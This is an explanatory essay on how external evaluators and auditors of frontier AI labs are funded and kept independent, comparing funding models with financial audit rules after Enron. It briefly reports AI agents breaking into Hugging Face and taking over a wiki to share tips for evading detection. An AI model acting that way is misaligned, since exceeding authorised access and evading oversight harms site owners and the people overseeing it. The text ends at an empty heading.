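# How to keep AI watchdogs independent when the AI industry funds them

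## Who checks AI companies, and how the checkers are paid

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each lab tests its own models and publishes claims about their safety, and a growing number of outsiders check those claims. The outsiders need skilled staff, computing power and often the lab's cooperation, and much of their money comes from the labs, the labs' employees or their investors. Anyone who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it, as accountants and credit-rating agencies have for decades. The problem is how to fund the checks without giving the labs influence over the results.

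### Evaluators, auditors and journalists

A watchdog is anyone whose job is to check AI companies on the public's behalf. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims. Its findings might include how often a model deceived its testers or how much it helped with dangerous biology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as young and specialised, with all its main organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, while Transluce favours "white-box" work, which examines a model's inner workings as well as its answers. Governments also run evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has a much smaller budget.

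*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, posted on the forum LessWrong, separates two jobs that are often both called "evaluation". One is to produce a piece of evidence, as a security tester does by trying to break in. The other is to judge whether all the evidence, most of it the company's own, supports the company's conclusion. The jobs require different skills, and the reviewer depends more on the company, because a tester with access to the model can rerun a test but a reviewer has only what the company hands over. Some evaluators are now seeking more access by embedding staff inside a lab, with access close to an employee's. This is still rare. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to the labs' live internal systems.

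An auditor is an evaluator that checks a company against a stated standard and gives an opinion that others rely on. The opinion is narrower than an evaluator's findings but carries more weight, because an investor or a regulator can act on it without reading the tests. Illinois's SB 315 has large frontier developers hire their own auditors. It requires them to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its rules, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes.

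Journalists work without a standard and usually without a contract. They publish accounts based on documents, interviews and leaks, and can report what a company would rather leave out of any agreed assessment. They seldom have the means to test a model themselves, and often rely on evaluators to explain what an incident meant.

### Independence, and the five powers inside "funding"

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. Financial auditors therefore distinguish independence in fact, which means being free of bias, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable, informed outsider would see the watchdog as free of bias. Either can exist without the other. For example, an unbiased evaluator may have a spouse who works at the lab, and an evaluator with no visible ties may be biased by the hope of a contract.

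An evaluator can refuse AI labs' money and still appear too close to them, as happened with METR, a nonprofit. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, recounts objections to METR's closeness to the industry. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left that company for METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said that it takes no money from frontier labs. These ties don't show that the investigation was biased, but they can still make METR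 look less independent. The industry answers that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are the ones who know how to test models. This is probably true, but it doesn't make the evaluators look more independent.

Labs have good reason to care what watchdogs publish. As *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out, investors and other funders decide where to put capital partly by scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), by media sentiment and by a company's record of incidents. A company that wants to shape such results has more than one way to do it, and "funding" is a loose word for five separate powers:

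1. supplying the money;
2. choosing the watchdog;
3. setting the scope, meaning which models and which risks the watchdog examines, and for how long;
4. controlling publication, whether by veto, by delay or by cutting passages;
5. ending the arrangement, or declining to renew it.

Suppose a lab called Halden wants an outside evaluator to assess, before release, whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Halden pays the fee, but a state agency picks the evaluator from a register, and the contract lets the evaluator publish everything except trade secrets. Halden can cancel the contract at thirty days' notice. It also decides that the evaluator will test only the version for sale, and not the stronger one its own engineers use. The evaluator does honest work and publishes a reassuring report about the less dangerous model. If a charity paid the fee instead, the report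 would be the same, because Halden would still decide which version was tested.

AI labs currently have much control over outside evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that such evaluation typically happens when a lab opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work, as Anthropic has done in its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. The paper warns of capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the interests of those it watches, and adds that evaluation on the labs' terms narrows the purpose of evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them, but the public has at least as much use for assessments that refute those claims.

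Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs access to models, and developers decide who gets it and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. Evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI evaluators, that they have to be careful about what they say because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

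### What the public record shows about the money

The best available count of who runs AI evaluations comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, what risks the lab looked for and which tests it relied on. The paper traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Labs ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per card.

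Outside evaluation is also thin because the same few evaluators appear in the cards of one developer after another. Some developers fund evaluators that help to evaluate them. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports many of the evaluators, and their money is significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance. This concentration is a worry even when every funder means well, because two evaluators that seem independent may share a funder, and a change in one foundation's priorities can weaken several evaluators in the same year.

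The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, a limitation stated in the paper. It therefore probably understates the labs' financial role, since it misses unreported payments. The effect on the concentration figure is harder to guess, because undisclosed money might come from the same large funders or from many small ones. The labs also write the system cards themselves, and separate research suggests that such documents leave things out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Although the 68% figure is a fair guide to who appears in the record, it is a poor measure of how much scrutiny a model received, because it counts an afternoon's test the same as a three-month investigation.

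### Why the question became pressing in September 2026

Until a series of incidents in 2026, who checks AI companies was mostly a subject for specialists. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers later found that it had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips for evading detection. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) described these events in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, published in Fortune on 12 September, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his response.

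Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination among governments worldwide. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it did so at once. Under that step, a team of evaluators, "such as METR", gets continuing access like an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei treats this step as the foundation of the others because a promise to slow down means little if outsiders cannot check that the company is keeping it.

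The pledge is generous on one of the five powers but does not address others. It lets the evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control, as Nolan reported. But Anthropic made the promise unilaterally, and a company can generally withdraw a promise it made that way. Amodei cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who work among a bank's employees, but the comparison is imperfect because supervisors answer to a public authority and the bank cannot remove them.

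*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that two other chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) counts Altman among those who agreed that development needed to slow. Musk also suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already proposed a standards body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release.

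Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that the man calling for the AI race to slow down was leading it and preparing to sell shares. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, made a similar point to Axios, saying that the labs' voluntary disclosures were good but depended on goodwill.

It was also unclear who should do the work. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top labs. The alternatives under discussion included the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, and the game programmer John Carmack. A contractor would avoid the charge of belonging to the safety researchers' social circle, but it would want to keep its client, so it would not look fully independent either.

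In the same weeks, California's governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators. In Washington, the administration preferred cooperation to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 29 September the administration unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

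It had no dates until 3 December, when Ashley Gold of the news site Semafor reported deadlines from an unnamed official and the White House confirmed them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

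The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, even though an auditor needs a standard to check against. Those standards are also internal, so a company could end up paying an auditor of its choice to measure it against its own rules. Amodei himself now wants more than pledges. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed writing testing, auditing and embedded evaluators into law.

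### The funding models compared

Under the company-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays its evaluator, with or without legal restraints. Donations come from foundations and individuals. A common fund holds money from several companies in a separate body that picks and pays the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, called the AI Assessment Fund. A levy is a charge that companies must by law pay towards their own oversight, and a public budget comes from general taxation. The table shows what each model, in its usual or proposed form, leaves under the company's control. The last two rows assume that the law also gives the watchdog access to the company, which could otherwise still refuse it.

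| Funding model | Supplies the money | Chooses the watchdog | Sets the scope | Controls publication | Can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays, private contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Company pays, under legal rules | Yes | Yes, perhaps from an approved list | In part | In part | In part |
| Donations | No | No, but it decides whom to admit | In part | Only through access terms | Yes, by closing access |
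| Common fund | Yes, with its rivals | No | No | No | Only by leaving the fund |
| Levy | Yes, by law | No | No | No | No |
| Public budget | No | No | No | No | No |

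## The case for letting companies pay their own evaluators

When a lab releases a more capable model, it creates risks for people who have no share in its profits. The simplest argument for having companies pay their evaluators is that the lab should pay to have those risks checked, as an aircraft maker pays for the tests its designs must pass. If a charity or the taxpayer pays instead, releasing a model costs the lab less than it costs everyone else.

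Fees also grow with the work. If a lab releases twice as many models, evaluators who charge per evaluation have twice as much to test and earn twice as much. A foundation's grant stays the same until the foundation raises it.

Evaluation is expensive because few people can do it. Anthropic told the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, that the people skilled in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) worked inside private labs. The labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. An evaluator that pays much less than the labs will lose its best testers to them. Both claims about the shortage come from the industry, however, and the NTIA's preferred response was more federal support for independent auditors, such as research money and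 computing power, and more evaluations run by the government itself. The shortage means that evaluators need a good deal of money, but it doesn't settle who should provide it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a basic audit, which takes a few weeks to a few months, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the most demanding kind costs several million dollars a year. The paper calls these figures very uncertain. Even the higher ones are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, but a charity that tried to pay for audits of every lab and every major release would soon run short of money.

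A lab may even want its evaluator to be strict. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, because buyers avoid goods that lack a trusted mark. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites it as an example of voluntary testing that works. The same could happen in AI if large customers and insurers refused unaudited models, because a lab would then gain nothing from an audit they didn't trust. This depends on customers being able to tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. They seldom can at present, because the contracts are confidential and evaluators have no common standard.

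### Apollo's market price

Apollo Research, which specializes in AI deception, generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), states that evaluators deserve fair compensation. It presents this arrangement as temporary, until the field has matured and other ways of paying evaluators look promising.

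Apollo sets conditions on the money it accepts. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, only payment under the evaluation contract. Employees with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it, and Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

The ban on side grants matters because such grants give an evaluator a reason to stay in a lab's favour. A contract at a market price pays for a defined piece of work, but a grant on top of that has no agreed product, so the lab can give or withhold it as it pleases. However, the published rules cover only the organisations that Apollo evaluates and don't mention money from a lab's investors or employees. That gap has become more important since January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public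 benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it can sell shares to outside investors.

The rule against outcome-dependent pay stops a lab from offering a bonus for a good result, but not from hiring a different evaluator after a bad one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one of them as a client loses a large part of its market. Accountants have long had a similar rule against contingent fees for audits, and it did not prevent the audit failure at Enron.

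### What Arthur Andersen sold to Enron

Financial audit is the best precedent for the company-pays model. Every company listed on an American stock exchange pays the firm that audits its accounts, and investors rely on the results. Illinois has adopted the same basic arrangement for large AI developers. But company payment works tolerably in finance because of the rules around it, many of which Congress wrote after Enron collapsed.

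Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy trader Enron from the mid-1980s until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used outside partnerships to keep debts and losses off its accounts, and Andersen had approved those accounts. A month before the bankruptcy, Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, the company's own check on its books, so the outside auditors were partly reviewing their own colleagues' work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that its accounting was aggressive, noted that the fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept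 it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting rules, objected to how Enron accounted for the partnerships, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen had plenty of access, with dozens of staff working permanently in Enron's headquarters, although Enron's managers hid some documents from them.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, had worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2001. Less than 1% of it came from Enron, so the firm as a whole could easily have given Enron up. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore isn't quite right to cite Enron as a case of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The dependence was in Andersen's Houston office and in David Duncan, the partner in charge, whose standing rested largely on that one client. A large firm can be financially independent of a client while the people who make the judgments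 are not. In a small AI evaluator with two or three customers, both the organisation and its staff depend on each customer.

Reputation was supposed to prevent this, since a firm that sells trust has much to lose from a scandal. But the risk of losing its business did not change Andersen's decisions in Houston. After its staff shredded Enron documents, prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice, and its clients left. A jury convicted it in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had long stopped auditing.

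### What Congress changed, and what AI evaluation lacks

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 left companies paying their own auditors, but it set rules for what else auditors could sell them, who could hire the auditors and who would inspect them. Researchers still disagree about how much fees alone bias an auditor.

The Act bars an auditor from selling an audit client bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit, the design of financial information systems and several other services. Anything else, such as tax advice, needs approval in advance from the audit committee, a group of the company's directors. AI evaluators have mostly voluntary limits of this kind, such as Apollo's, and the labs' own idea of outside assessment mixes auditing with consulting. The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs for an outside assessor:

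- **Confirmation** means checking the lab's own tests, by rerunning them, by reviewing their design, or by asking whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion.
- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses.
- **Supplementation** means lending the lab specialists or extra staff for its own assessment.

Supplementation is consulting, and there is nothing wrong with a lab paying for it. The problem arises when one firm does several of these jobs for the same lab, which the Forum's report allows. If an evaluator helps a lab design its test for biological weapons and later gives an opinion on whether the test was adequate, it is reviewing its own work, as Andersen was. The report also notes that a review of methods is most valuable early, while the lab can still change the design. This is sensible engineering advice, but a reviewer who follows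 it helps to design the tests. The Forum lists independence of judgment among the marks of a good assessment, but it describes what its members do or have considered and sets no standards for them.

Auditors can go easier on a client they know well, even if they earn no consulting fees from it. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit leave a client's account after five years. It also bars a firm from auditing a client whose chief financial officer, or another top executive, was on the firm's audit team for that client within the past year. AI evaluators face no general rule of either kind. Rotation would be hard to introduce now because a small evaluator may have only one or two people who understand a given lab's systems.

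The audit committee is probably the most important change. Before 2002, the managers who prepared the accounts often chose the firm that checked them. The Act gives the power to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor to directors who are not managers of the company and take no consulting fees from it. The company still pays the auditor, but its managers no longer control the money. AI labs have no such requirement. Under the White House Accord, companies are to hire their auditors a month before their independent board committees are due to meet, so managers will probably choose the first auditors.

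American securities law makes it awkward for a listed company to dismiss its auditor. The company must announce the change within days and disclose any recent accounting disagreements, and the departing firm states publicly whether it agrees with the company's statement. An AI lab can let an evaluator's contract lapse without telling anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor, but a duty to announce and explain a dismissal would be simpler and cost almost nothing.

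Auditors can also be sued by investors who bought shares on the strength of false accounts they approved. AI evaluators usually work under private contracts, and someone harmed by a model would probably struggle to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. *Frontier AI Auditing* is at least as concerned about the opposite problem, lawsuits against evaluators over honest work, and proposes legal safe harbours for those who follow good practice, so long as these leave no gap in liability. Liability also works only after someone discovers the error. Bankruptcy exposed Enron's accounts, but a dangerous ability that an AI evaluator missed may go unnoticed until it has done serious harm.

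Finally, an outside board inspects financial auditors. Before 2002 the large accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a favourable review that Andersen publicised in January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can punish them. A fee that the law imposes mainly on listed companies funds the board. AI evaluation has no equivalent, although *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends one and calls it an "auditor of auditors". So far, oversight of AI looks more like the old system of mutual review. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have assessed each other's models.

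All of these rules depend on an accounting standard, and AI has nothing comparable. An auditor who objects to a company's figures can point to the rule they break. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that without technical standards, assessors design their tests inconsistently and outsiders struggle to compare the results. A lab can therefore dismiss an unwelcome finding as a difference of method, and a nervous evaluator can discount its own finding for the same reason.

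The finance rules haven't made it safe for companies to pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that conflicts of interest have continued since 2002, and that auditors can focus on procedure and miss the larger problem. It also mentions Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Sarbanes-Oxley didn't apply to Wirecard, so the collapse counts against company-paid auditing in general more than against the American reforms.

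### How much assurance a lab can pay for

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, defines an audit of a frontier lab as rigorous third-party verification of the lab's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to information that the public can't see. The paper recommends that auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence.

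The auditor examines the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A lab runs many models at once, and the riskiest may never go on sale. The paper calls this problem "portfolio blindness", and the reassuring report on Halden's model had this flaw.

Audits differ in how much they take on trust, and the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Independence rules |
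|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's interface, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Waiting periods between jobs, income from several sources, disclosed terms |
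| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Payment from a source other than the company; a body that can inspect the audit |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Very little | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

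The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but notes that some other industries would not call work at that level an audit. In January it estimated that AAL-3 might become feasible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

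As the last column shows, the paper's scheme lets a lab pay for an audit only at the two lower levels, where the auditor assumes that the lab is not lying. From AAL-3 upwards, where the auditor is supposed to catch deliberate concealment, the money has to come from elsewhere. This is a sensible place to draw the line because much of the work at the lower levels is finding honest mistakes, which a well-meaning company wants to hear about and will gladly pay to find. A company that is hiding something, as Enron was, wants the auditor to fail.

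The paper therefore gives only qualified support to company payment. It calls for a private auditing industry under public supervision, on the grounds that governments struggle to keep expert staff and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. Both are reasons to have private auditors do the work, but a public body could pay them. The paper also calls for urgently exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of its authors work for evaluators such as Apollo, METR and Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits, so its doubts about company money are more credible than its support for private auditors.

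### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to embed evaluators, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will evaluate and red-team models, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Being embedded will also let them follow release decisions and question Anthropic's staff directly. Faculty has some standing in the field, and eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* described AI safety as a central theme of Accenture's purchase of the company.

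Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), describes the companies as "committing" the money, but Anthropic uses the weaker word "expect". If they follow through, each will spend about $200 million a year, more than twice the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $200 million would buy about 200 audits a year at AAL-2. This is the strongest case for letting companies pay, because few donors could supply such sums and a legislature would take much longer than six days to approve them.

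Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, and is paying for now because neither exists yet. The admission is to Anthropic's credit, but it is also a reason to ask for an end date, since a temporary arrangement with a five-year investment plan can easily become permanent. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, Accenture's staff may get access close to that of AAL-3, but their work can't count as an audit at that level as long as Anthropic pays them.

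The fee is only part of the money that passes between the two companies. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reported that in December 2025 they formed a multi-year alliance with its own division, the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to bring Anthropic's model Claude to its clients, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic also announced that the two companies would jointly invest in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they would design new products. By September 2026, according to Stanciuc, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

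Accenture is thus Anthropic's customer, sales partner and evaluator. A public finding that Claude is unsafe would damage a product that Accenture's own consultants recommend. However, Accenture learns how Claude fails in practice by installing it for hundreds of businesses, which Anthropic gives as a reason for choosing the firm. Accenture also has a strong interest in finding faults before its clients do. But it can do that privately, and it gains much less from telling the public. Its clients might also blame it for the news.

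*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on the day of the announcement, holds that labs should not own or govern the organisations they embed, that pay should not depend on findings, and that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the lab. Anthropic does not own Accenture, and no one has reported that pay depends on results. Accenture plainly fails the last condition. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a joint business group and the largest deployment of Claude Code would exceed any reasonable threshold.

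Financial audit rules would lead to the same conclusion. American rules bar an audit firm from direct business relationships with an audit client, except as an ordinary customer. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months because it had broken that rule. The firm had audited the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants earned large fees installing PeopleSoft's software, and the two companies had marketed their services together. Accenture's position is very similar. The judge did not accept that Ernst & Young's auditors and consultants could be treated as separate firms, which weakens any reply from Accenture that Faculty is a specialist unit and can work apart from its consultants. Faculty's profits also go to the same shareholders. Accenture itself began as the consulting arm of the audit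 firm Andersen and broke away in 2000.

However, the Forum's condition excludes many of the firms that could supply evaluators in large numbers. KPMG, a Big Four accounting firm, is another example. Fortune (2026) reported that KPMG was giving Claude to every employee in 138 countries and becoming Anthropic's preferred consulting partner for private equity firms. Accounting firms deal with the same restriction by choosing whether to audit or consult for each client, and thousands of listed companies provide enough work of both kinds. AI has only a few frontier labs, and Accenture struck a similar partnership with OpenAI days before its deal with Anthropic. To evaluate the leading labs under the condition, a consulting firm would have to stop selling their products before it knew whether evaluation alone could support the business.

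## The case for refusing company money and living on donations

An evaluator can avoid Accenture's difficulty by selling nothing to the labs. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, takes no payment from labs for its evaluations and relies mostly on donations. Transluce also relies largely on donations, but some of its donors work at the labs. Both still receive money from people who have grown rich from AI or hope to, and critics argue that this undermines their independence.

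### What METR refuses and what it accepts

In a fundraising appeal, METR explained that part of its role is to assess the labs' arguments that their models are safe, and that these arguments increasingly depend on details of training and safeguards. Assessing such arguments is largely a matter of judgment, so outsiders might not notice a small bias.

METR has tightened its rules as lab employees have become richer. At the time of that appeal, it accepted gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that by March 2026 METR refused money from AI executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and had turned down other gifts too. Its donation page, *Why donate?*, now rules out any gift "made by or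 at the direction of" frontier lab employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through donor-advised funds, charities that legally own the money but normally send it where the donor suggests.

METR does accept free use of the labs' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for use. METR calls this free supply "significant". Ottenheimer (2026), a hostile critic, points out in *METR DFIR Role* that METR's investigation of OpenAI used roughly $400,000 of credits OpenAI had donated. That is about the price of a basic audit. METR can't pay salaries with credits, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, so they create a weaker tie than a fee would. But if a lab withdrew its credits, METR would have to raise the money elsewhere or do less research.

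Even if a watchdog refuses a fee, the lab can still limit what it sees and publishes. According to Ottenheimer, OpenAI could redact METR's report. It also chose the 285 transcripts the investigators used on their first two visits, and they didn't get the full set until the third.

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute also gives money, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. The list on METR's website doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell whether two or three donors supply most of the money. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date and size of every donation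 of $70,000 or more to that research institute, and METR could easily publish the same details.

### What METR gives up

METR says that difficulty growing its team is the main limit on its research, and that its hiring depends partly on fundraising. It needs people who could work at a frontier lab, and the labs' pay has soared. In September 2026 it advertised a computer forensics job at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, as Ottenheimer notes. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main programmes (assessing risk, measuring abilities and testing the systems that monitor AI agents) could use about $5 million in 2026. At the middle of that salary range, $5 million would pay for about ten people and nothing else. All three together would cost $15 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year under its agreement with Accenture.

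METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with helping the organisation hire researchers, operations staff and policy staff. In the same months, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which it had access to their most capable internal models. So donations can support at least one leading evaluator. It is much less certain that they could support ten, because METR is probably the best-known organisation in the field and attracts donors more easily than a newcomer would.

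### Transluce's income from lab employees

Transluce has looser funding rules than METR and relies on disclosure and a set of limits. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows money from AI developers and their employees, including fees for evaluations, but bars any funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. Transluce must publish the share of its revenue that comes from these sources each year. It must also label any evaluation that a developer paid for and require the developer to do the same, including when the developer shows the results to a regulator. As of November, Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

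Transluce also holds no shares in AI developers. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, can't evaluate that developer's systems, and a spouse's interest counts too. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given Transluce money. Including competitors is a good idea, because a donor with Anthropic shares might gain from a harsh report about OpenAI.

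In 2025 Transluce received 38% of its revenue from the personal holdings of employees at Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%). All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing directly. The share from people with a stake in AI may well be higher, because the policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they made the gift. The 32% would not include a gift from an outside investor, or from an engineer who had left Anthropic a month earlier with millions of dollars in shares.

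If half of the gifts from Anthropic employees stopped, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue, since those gifts make up 32% of it. For an organisation with a $10 million budget and fifty staff (round numbers, not Transluce's own), that would mean losing $1.6 million and perhaps eight jobs. The remaining gifts from Anthropic employees would make up 19% of the reduced revenue (16 parts in 84). Transluce would therefore look less dependent on these donors in its next disclosure, just after the loss had shown how much it depended on them.

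A firewall could stop those donors from reading drafts, suggesting topics or asking for changes, but evaluators would still know that the donors might not give again next year, and could worry about it without any threat. Savings would help more. If Transluce put aside a sum equal to one year's gifts from Anthropic employees, it could lose half of those gifts for two years without cutting its spending. Binding multi-year commitments would have a similar effect.

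The 32% could come from one co-founder or from a hundred engineers, and the difference matters. Engineers with different views of their employer are unlikely to stop giving all at once over a critical report, and some probably give because they want Anthropic watched. A co-founder has far more at stake in the company's reputation. METR's old rule excluded senior decision-makers for this reason, and Transluce would do well to adopt it.

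### Donors who own part of the labs

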